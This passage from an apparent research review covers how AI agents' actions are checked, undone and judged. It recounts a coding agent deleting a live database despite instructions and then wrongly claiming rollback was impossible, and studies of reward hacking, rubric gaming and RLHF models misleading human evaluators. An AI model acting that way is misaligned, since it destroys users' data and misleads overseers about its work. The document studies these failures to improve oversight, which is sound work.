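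All 11 extra catches occur because, once the agent has read any data, the gate treats fetching a web page as a way to leak it, since the request itself can carry information out. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web fetches as ordinary reading, the total fell back to 18. The result is a good reason to watch web requests, but it is little evidence about the five classes. The nine additions also look small partly because the simple rule already asked 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per harmless run, and people learn to click through requests that frequent.

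### What recovery depended on

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an action works. The simplest method is a snapshot, a copy of the earlier state saved before the agent acts. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and in some versions a colleague edited it afterward. The researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's change.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the snapshot | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge the versions |
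|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

Restoring the snapshot worked as intended, but it also destroyed someone else's work. The same thing happened in a database, where an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased the user's row. In Git, which tracks versions of code, a colleague added a commit after the agent's. Undoing "the last commit" then removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

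Recovery also depended on small differences in software. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a simple form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The existence of an undo command therefore isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general.

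### A deleted production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, described on X how a coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building. Replit, whose service both writes and hosts apps, made the agent. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

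The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He said the company kept backups that let users restore a whole project, and that it had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones.

The data survived because the platform had saved earlier states that the agent's command did not destroy. Lemkin's instruction had not protected the data, and the agent was wrong about what could be recovered. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given them up.

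### When the only remedy is compensation

Restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email, so the sender can only follow it with a correction. This is a compensating action, which leaves the first effect in place and tries to make the result acceptable. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes compensation from exact undoing and applies the distinction to an agent whose user changes her mind halfway through a task. If the agent has only read files or taken steps that it can exactly reverse, the change is easy to accommodate. If it has booked a ticket with a cancellation fee, somebody has to pay the fee, and a better model or plan can't avoid that once the booking exists. The agent has to reduce this risk earlier, by choosing tools whose actions can be undone or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

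When a user changes a request partway through a task, one method finds the earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the new request and goes back to just before it. Suppose an agent planning a conference booked a hotel at step 6 and a caterer at step 9, and the organizer now wants a different hotel. The agent keeps steps 1 to 5, cancels everything from step 6 onward, and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks, this method gave results of about the same quality as starting over and discarded about one-fifteenth as many completed steps.

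Zhai and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest point to return to, assuming that going back further always costs more. But the method cancels every booking made after that point, including one for a caterer who would have suited the new hotel just as well. Canceling only the conflicting booking could be cheaper. The simulated tools also came with correct reversibility labels, and Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests that this is a lot to assume.

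Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further and block an action in advance if they can't find a way to reverse it. Before each change, their program searches a handwritten list of tools for a sequence of steps that would undo it. Each step has a score from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (exactly reversible), and the sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

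If undoing a booking takes two steps that score 1.0 and 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81, just above the 0.80 threshold. A single step that scores 0 blocks the action.

They tried this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the retail tasks, the score of one of the stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The program had blocked its attempts to process returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but are often what the customer wants.

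Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an undo sequence. Kang and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact inverses as ways to undo a change. The airline list contains none, so this version refused nearly every change. It improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method in the same set of tests. As with Zhao and colleagues' reversed forecasts, an agent can look safer only because it does less. Reversibility is more useful for deciding how much checking an action needs than for deciding whether anyone should take it.

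### Archive, wait, then delete

A waiting period splits an irreversible action into a reversible step and a final one. For example, an email program can hold each message for 30 seconds before sending it, and a storage service can keep deleted files for a month before erasing them. The wait helps only if something is likely to reveal a mistake before the wait ends.

Moving 20 of the 1,000 unused backups to an archive for a month without complaints is weak evidence that all 1,000 can be safely deleted. If, as in the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 will be needed at some point over five years, a batch of 20 contains about one of them. The chance that somebody asks for it in the first month is about 1 in 60, so the month will almost certainly pass without complaints whether or not deleting all the backups is a mistake.

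Archiving all 1,000 is more informative, and it is still reversible. If the 50 requests are spread evenly over the five years, a longer wait saves more of the needed files:

| Wait before permanent deletion | Needed backups requested in time | Needed backups lost |
|---|---|---|
| One month | about 1 | about 49 |
| Six months | 5 | 45 |
| One year | 10 | 40 |
| Five years | 50 | 0 |

The small first batch still catches quick failures. For example, a scheduled job that looks for a file in its old place will break within days. The company can also test the archive right away by restoring a random sample of backups. If 60 restored backups all open correctly, the share of unreadable ones is probably below 5%.

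After that, the agent can archive the rest, but it should not hold the credentials that delete files from the archive. The company should wait to delete the archived files until after events that would expose a need for them, such as the audit in March, instead of picking a round number of days. It can discover some needs sooner, for instance by checking the newer backups for corruption during the wait.

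The company can then permanently delete the files in batches sorted by what they contain, starting with those that have an identical copy elsewhere. A longer wait is of almost no help with backups that might matter only in a rare disaster, so the company has to weigh the cost of keeping them against a loss it can't measure in advance.

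## Training and selecting agents on judged results

A judge's verdict on one piece of work can also affect what an agent produces next. Developers often have an agent attempt the same task several times and keep an attempt that a judge accepts. They also train models on attempts that a judge scored well. Both practices repeat the judge's mistakes many times.

### How a verdict becomes a filter or a reward

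The simplest way to use a verdict as a filter is resampling, in which the agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt. Alternatively, the developer can collect a fixed number of attempts and take the highest-scoring one. Like resampling, this does not change the model.

To change the model, a developer can have it imitate the accepted attempts. Another option is reinforcement learning, where the score itself serves as the reward. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, perhaps eight, and the judge scores each of them. If attempt $i$ gets the score $R_i$, its advantage is

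$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a judge gives two of four attempts a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, but one of the accepted attempts is wrong. Both accepted attempts have an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the wrong one as strongly as the right one.

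### What extra attempts can't fix

Suppose an agent is right with probability $p$ on each attempt, and a judge accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. In these terms, the earlier formula for the harmful share of accepted actions gives the wrong share of accepted answers:

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pt}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a fifth attempt is no better than the first, and discarding rejected attempts doesn't change the mix of those the judge accepts.

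In Li's study of code judges, GPT-6 Sol accepted about 78% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones at the median. An agent that is right only 5% of the time on a hard task would produce 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones in 1,000 attempts. At those rates, the judge would accept 39 of the right answers and 380 of the wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted answers would be wrong. It would accept a single attempt 42% of the time and at least one of five attempts 93% of the time. Extra attempts therefore make the agent much more likely to return an answer, but that answer is still about 91% likely to be wrong.

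| How often the agent is right | Wrong share of accepted answers, $f$ = 40% | Wrong share of accepted answers, $f$ = 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 49% |
| 20% | 67% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 3% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on two sets of short programming problems. They used each set's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, however many attempts they made.

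This is compatible with Li's finding that judges accept a larger share of a strong agent's failures. A weak agent fails much more often, so more of its accepted work can be wrong even if the judge catches a larger share of its failures.

When tasks vary in difficulty, extra attempts can increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time on half its tasks and 5% of the time on the rest, with the same judge. After one attempt per task, 36% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the agent keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer for every task, that share rises to 48%, because most of the additional answers come from the hard tasks.

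Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in their data. They counted each right answer as a gain of 1 and each wrong answer that passed the tests as a loss, whose size they varied. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even assuming that computing was free. With a large enough loss, making no attempts was best. The share of passing answers that were wrong rose much faster with extra attempts for some models than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

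A later paper on mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), found a similar limit. Automatic checks scored the models higher than people did, however many attempts the models made. On harder problem sets, more of the solutions that passed the automatic checks were faulty.

### Why an error rate can change during training

The formula treats $f$ as fixed, but a judge doesn't accept all kinds of wrong answer equally often. If $q_j$ is the share of wrong answers that are of kind $j$, and $f_j$ is how often the judge accepts that kind, then

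$$f = \sum_j q_j f_j.$$

Suppose 90% of an agent's errors are obvious and 10% are plausible, and the judge accepts 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the plausible ones. The overall false-acceptance rate is 17%. Training on the judge's scores rewards the plausible errors more often. If they grow to 70% of all errors, the rate rises to 59%, even though the judge hasn't changed. A false-acceptance rate measured before training is therefore a poor estimate of the rate afterward.

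In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a judge to observe reward hacking. The judge scored each answer's quality and added a bonus of 0.5 for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or the model's praise of its own answer. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the total and recorded the quality score separately.

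In six of eight combinations of flaw and task, the model learned to exploit the flaw. The total score kept rising while the quality score fell or stopped improving. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training, and tended to begin later when the feature had seldom accompanied good answers early in training. In the other two, the model didn't exploit the flaw during the experiment, possibly because it almost never produced the feature by chance. So a judge that seems reliable for the first few hundred steps may still have a flaw that the model hasn't yet learned to exploit.

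On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, training without a planted flaw raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the planted bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Wang and colleagues planted the flaws deliberately, so the experiment can't measure how common such flaws are in ordinary judges.

### Judges that helped coding agents

Most of the favorable evidence comes from code. In an early example, *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) had an agent make 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified and then chose one patch per task. The agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt. At least one of the 26 patches was correct on 64.4% of the tasks, so no method of choosing among them could score higher than that.

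Choosing patches with either model-written tests or a judge leveled off at 42% to 43%. Using both reached 51% because their errors differed. The tests often didn't distinguish one patch from another, while the judge's scores partly reflected the agent's stated reasoning instead of its patch.

A judge that is good at picking the best attempt may still be bad for training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges that were almost equally good at picking attempts. One raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points and the other by 4.5. When their scores were used as training rewards, the first judge produced steady improvement and the second made training collapse.

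Their explanation is that picking an attempt only requires a correct one to score highest, whereas training uses the score of every attempt. The first judge was better at separating correct attempts from failed ones (its AUROC was 0.095 higher), and its calibration error was about a third of the second's. The second judge often gave failed attempts high scores and correct ones low scores, which pushes the model toward the failures during training. The judges differed in both separation and calibration, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

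Shum and colleagues then built a better judge, SWE-RM, and trained it on trajectories labeled by running tests. They added its score, between 0 and 1, to a reward of 1 for passing the tests, so a patch that passed never ranked below one that failed. The score mainly affected the ranking of patches with the same test result. An agent trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone.

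The difference is only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so part of it may be chance, but the combined reward also did best on four other coding benchmarks. With the judge alone, the agent improved quickly at first but made less progress later.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, based an agent's reward on a judge's verdicts instead of tests. The judge compared four patches for the same problem and identified the correct ones with 72.2% accuracy. Training on its verdicts raised the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 10 points, to 26.2%, so a judge that is wrong more than a quarter of the time can still provide a useful reward. Using the judge to choose among several patches raised the rate further, to 32.8%.

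*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that scores patches without running the code and came close to matching executed tests. The judge writes two to four questions about a patch, such as whether it could break another part of the project. Separate copies of the model search the code for answers, and the judge scores the patch based on what they find.

The researchers first used the judge to filter an agent's training data. Training on all 16,000 of its recorded attempts didn't improve the agent, but training on the 4,000 that the judge scored highest did. They then used the judge's scores as the reward in a second stage of training.

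| Reward in the second stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (result of the first stage) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| An older judge's score | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| The Dockerless judge's score | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Test results | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The agent trained on the judge's scores scored within 1.3 points of the one trained on test results. Training on test results added at most 3.6 points in this stage, though, so there was little room for the two to differ. The filter's result may be more impressive, because it worked about as well as collecting attempts in environments where the agent could run the code.

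Like Ugare and Chandra's judge, this one was given a correct patch for each problem. It was also trained on patches with known test results from 3,700 problems. Searching the code raised its AUROC on SWE-bench Verified only from 0.783 to 0.810.

### Training that misled human evaluators

Developers also train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they usually train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the main model on the reward model's scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

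The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests. In each task, the evaluators judged the model's work on 250 questions without knowing whether it came from before or after training.

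| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After | False acceptance before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on ratings for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model based on general user preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more of the work after the models were trained, although the models were hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, partly because the trained models made up more convincing evidence, such as quotations with statistics.

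For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available instead of using human judgments, because they had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. The trained model then wrote wrong programs that were harder to read and also passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators spent slightly more time on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

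When the researchers trained a model on whether its work was actually correct, its accuracy improved and it misled people much less often. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The models were small and are now old, and people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

In 2026, several groups found similar problems with AI judges that grade answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "advises the patient to call an ambulance". The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Developers use rubrics for work that has no executable test, including medical advice.

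In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

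If the judge had only been too generous throughout, its scores would not have moved in the opposite direction from the stronger judge's. But the stronger judge also makes errors, and those could have changed as the answers changed.

**The training judge can misapply the rubric.** *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, the panel checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. Common mistakes included giving full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

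When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the new credits on medical questions, with no upward trend. They ran each setup only once, but they found the same growth in wrong credits when they trained two larger models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

**The rubric can reward the wrong things even when the judge applies it correctly.** The same panel of models compared a model's medical answers from before and after training under the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training for 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and very little penalized errors or padding.

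*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this to adding up scores on separate criteria. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on other criteria, which physicians wrote and the training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

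The incentive was already visible when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shi and colleagues' checks of finished documents had a similar weakness, because a wrong headline figure barely changed a weighted average.

Making the answers shorter didn't help much. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only when the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also specified failures that would void a group, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still below the untrained model's 54.1.

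A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so these scores aren't clinicians' own verdicts. The untrained model also scored high partly because it gave cautious answers, which left out much of what the rubrics asked for. Training on rubrics can work well, too: on writing tasks, two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's answers.

**A model can also earn credit by claiming that its answers are correct.** *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that learned to make such claims, which the judge sometimes rewarded. Its scores fell when the researchers required the judge to quote supporting text for each content criterion. In one training run, all eight attempts received full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric scores could not teach the model to prefer any better ones among them.

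Changing the rubric during training can slow the damage. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. In the later part of training on science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score from 50.4% to about 57%, but the score still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing the rubric before training.

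### What separates the good results from the bad

The successful coding judges had all learned from patches known to be correct or incorrect, and they judged whether the patch as a whole solved the problem. The rubric judges were general-purpose models that gave credit for separate features of an answer. Dockerless also had a correct patch to compare against, and SWE-RM worked best when test results stayed in the reward.

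Comparisons within the studies suggest that these differences matter, and that code isn't simply an easier subject. The harm decreased when Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge, when *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed how the criteria combined, and when Wen and colleagues replaced the imperfect reward with the true one. But none of the studies compared a judge trained on known outcomes with an ordinary rubric judge on the same medical questions, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes.

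The coding results may also be somewhat overstated, because researchers measured success with the same kind of tests that had supplied the judges' training labels. If an agent learned to write patches that satisfied both the judge and the tests but that a maintainer would reject, the researchers would have counted those patches as successes.

The coding judges were useful because the outcomes were known, which is usually not the case for actions that nobody can test. Suppose the company with 1,000 unused backups trained its agent on whether a manager approved each deletion list. The agent could learn to write lists that looked tidy and safe to the manager, and the company might not find out for years which deletions were mistakes.

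A developer who trains on such approvals can at least check the agent regularly with a second verifier that isn't used for training. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which made it too expensive to run on every attempt but affordable every 20 steps. According to the stronger judge, the model was at its best around step 200 to 240, when the training judge's score was still rising. After training, the developer needs to measure the judge's false-acceptance rate again on the new agent's work.

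## Choosing whether to act, ask, stage or wait

Whether an agent should go ahead depends on how often the verifier is wrong, how much the action would help if it is good, and how much harm it would do if it is bad.

### How unlikely harm has to be

Suppose an action brings a benefit $B$ if it is good and a loss $L$ if it is bad, and refusing it changes nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the action is bad, acting is worth $(1-p)B - pL$ on average. This is positive only if

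$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}.$$

If deleting a backup saves $1 of storage and losing a needed one costs $200, the agent should delete it only if the chance that somebody will need it is below 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. Only the ratio of loss to benefit matters, so rough amounts are often enough. The loss has to include harm to other people, such as customers whose records disappear. Under this rule, one huge loss counts the same as many small ones that add up to the same amount, so a company that a single mistake could ruin should set a lower threshold.

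An approval changes $p$. The earlier formula for the harmful share of accepted actions, here called $p'$, is a case of Bayes' rule. With the same symbols ($b$ for the base rate, $\alpha$ for false acceptance and $\beta$ for false rejection), it is simplest as odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}.$$

Suppose 2% of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and two checks both approve every harmless action. One check catches 89% of the harmful actions and the other catches 13.6%.

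| | No check | Check that catches 13.6% | Check that catches 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 20 | about 17 | about 2 |
| Harmful share of approved actions | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Net result if L = 200B | −3,020B | −2,476B | +540B |
| Net result if L = 1,000B | −19,020B | −16,300B | −1,220B |

When the loss is 200 times the benefit, the threshold is about 0.5%, so only the better check's approval is enough. At 1,000 times, the threshold is about 0.1%, and neither check's approval is enough. The catch rates come from the classifier and the human testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, and all the other numbers are invented.

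The result depends on both the share of proposals that are harmful and the accuracy of the check. If more than about 4.3% of proposals were harmful, even the better check's approval would not be enough to justify acting at 200 to 1. On the unclear requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, the gate approved unsafe and safe actions at almost the same rate, so its approval would barely change the odds of harm.

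### Making the loss smaller

If no available check brings the probability of harm below the threshold, the company can try to raise the threshold by reducing the loss. Suppose it makes a backup before the agent acts, and restoring it would work nine times out of ten with little further loss. A loss of 1,000B then falls to about 100B on average, and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

Staging can help more with an action that affects many people, such as a new refund policy. If the company tries the policy on 1% of customers and always stops if it is harmful, the loss from a bad policy is 10B instead of 1,000B, and the threshold rises to about 9%. But if the trial misses one harmful policy in ten, the average loss from a bad policy is about 109B and the threshold is only 0.9%. Nearly all of that loss comes from harms the trial misses, so starting with fewer customers would barely help.

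### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Another option is to require a second approval. If two reviewers each miss 11% of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1.2% of them. But mistakes are often related. Two copies of the same model may misread the same command, two different models may rely on the same out-of-date list of files, and a model and an engineer may both lack information about the March audit.

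Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers' miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the chance that both miss a harmful action is

$$m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

The table applies it to two reviewers who each miss 11%, again with a 2% base rate and no false rejections.

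| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both miss | Harmful share after two approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 3.7% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 11% | 0.22% |

If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, two approvals easily meet the 0.1% threshold. If the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, two approvals don't meet it, and if the correlation is 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

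Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern still holds, switching to more accurate models reduces the number of mistakes but makes a second model less likely to catch those that remain.

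Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for grouped deletions, nine such votes carry about as much information as

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

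independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the pattern also appears on questions whose answers are less open to interpretation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

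Knowing how often pairs of models fail together isn't enough to predict how often a whole panel will fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. Voting can't correct a mistake that all the models make. However, 17 is a small number, and a faulty answer key could explain some of these failures.

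Choosing a second model from a different company may help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge the same factual claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depends on how often each model errs, so a more independent second model that makes more mistakes can leave it unchanged.

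Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. If both models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. The method misses a shared error when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are then consistent. For the backups, a company could ask in separate conversations whether a file is safe to delete and whether the company needs to keep it.

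A second reviewer is more useful if it looks at different evidence. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyze 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer assigned to look for such evidence might have caught some of these mistakes, though the study didn't test this.

### When to ask a person

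Suppose that asking reduces the payoff by $c$, and that the person asked knows for certain whether the action is good. Asking is then worth $(1-p)B - c$. It is better than acting straight away if $pL > c$, and better than refusing if $(1-p)B > c$.

An action can therefore pass the threshold and still be worth asking about. In the example where a needed backup is worth 200 times the saving, the better check leaves a 0.22% chance of harm. Acting has a positive expected value, but a certain answer would avoid an average loss of 45 cents per $1 saved. Interrupting a manager about one file probably costs more than that. But if one answer covers 100 similar files, each saving $1, asking is worth up to about $45. The answer is worth less if the manager is only guessing, because it is then another imperfect approval.

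The agent also has to notice that there is something to ask about. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing instruction or two conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses would get no pair completely right.

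On average, the 17 models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models held back no more reliably when the action would change something than when the task was only to produce a report. When the problem appeared during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

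The benchmark doesn't cover the newest models. A language model wrote its tasks, although three people each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting, so the bias toward acting isn't inevitable. Still, it seems unwise to rely only on the agent to decide when to ask. Fixed rules can require it to ask before certain actions, and it can be made to confirm that a replacement flight is available before it cancels the old one.

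### Judges that pass on difficult cases

A judge can also hand over the cases it is unsure about. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, describe how to choose the confidence level below which it should do so:

1. People supply the right verdict for a sample of cases, 500 in one of the tests.
2. The judge gives its own verdict on each case, with a confidence score.
3. A program starts with a very high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it. At each level it calculates a cautious upper limit on the error rate among the cases above the threshold.
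4. The program stops before that limit exceeds the target. In use, cases below the threshold go to a stronger model, and those that no model is confident about get no automatic verdict.

The choice of confidence score matters because models are often overconfident. Jung and colleagues showed the judge examples of different people's preferences, asked it for several verdicts, and used the level of agreement as its confidence score. For GPT-4-turbo, on one set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 percentage points to 10.

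Jung and colleagues then tested their procedure on choosing the better of two summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. Trusting GPT-4-turbo whenever its confidence reached 90% covered 89.6% of cases, but met the target in only 42.0% of 1,000 repeated trials. Their procedure met it in 90.8% of trials, in line with its guarantee, but covered only 55.7% of cases. The models are old, and the guarantee concerns agreement with people, who may be wrong.

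*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar method to factual questions. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it gives no verdict. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. But with a 5% target, the judges gave verdicts on at most about 2% of cases in the two hardest sets. With a 20% target, web search let one judge give verdicts on 82% of a hard set, up from 7%.

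Even a 5% error rate is far above the thresholds for harmful actions in the earlier examples. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of approvals are harmful, the 3/n bound requires about 600 approved cases with known outcomes, none of them harmful. A 0.1% threshold requires about 3,000.

The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the sample. A new version of the agent may make mistakes that are harder for the judge to recognize, as Li found for code. And the guarantees are averages over all accepted cases, so a judge could meet a 1% target overall while being wrong about every backup that the law requires the company to keep, if such backups are rare enough.

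### Raising an alarm during a run

An agent may take dozens of steps, and a judge that scores each one has many chances to raise a false alarm. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, describe a test that limits the false-alarm rate over the whole run. After step $t$, it calculates

$$M_t = \frac{\text{probability of the scores so far if the run will fail}}{\text{probability of the scores so far if the run will succeed}}.$$

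The ratio $M_t$ is 10 if the scores so far are ten times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The test raises an alarm the first time $M_t$ passes a fixed threshold. If the probabilities were known exactly, the chance of $M_t$ ever reaching $1/\alpha$ in a successful run would be at most $\alpha$, however long the run. A threshold of 10 would cause false alarms in at most 10% of successful runs.

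In practice, developers have to estimate the ratio from a few hundred past runs. To allow for errors in the estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues take a separate group of successful runs, record the highest value the ratio reached in each, and set the threshold so that few of those runs would have triggered an alarm.

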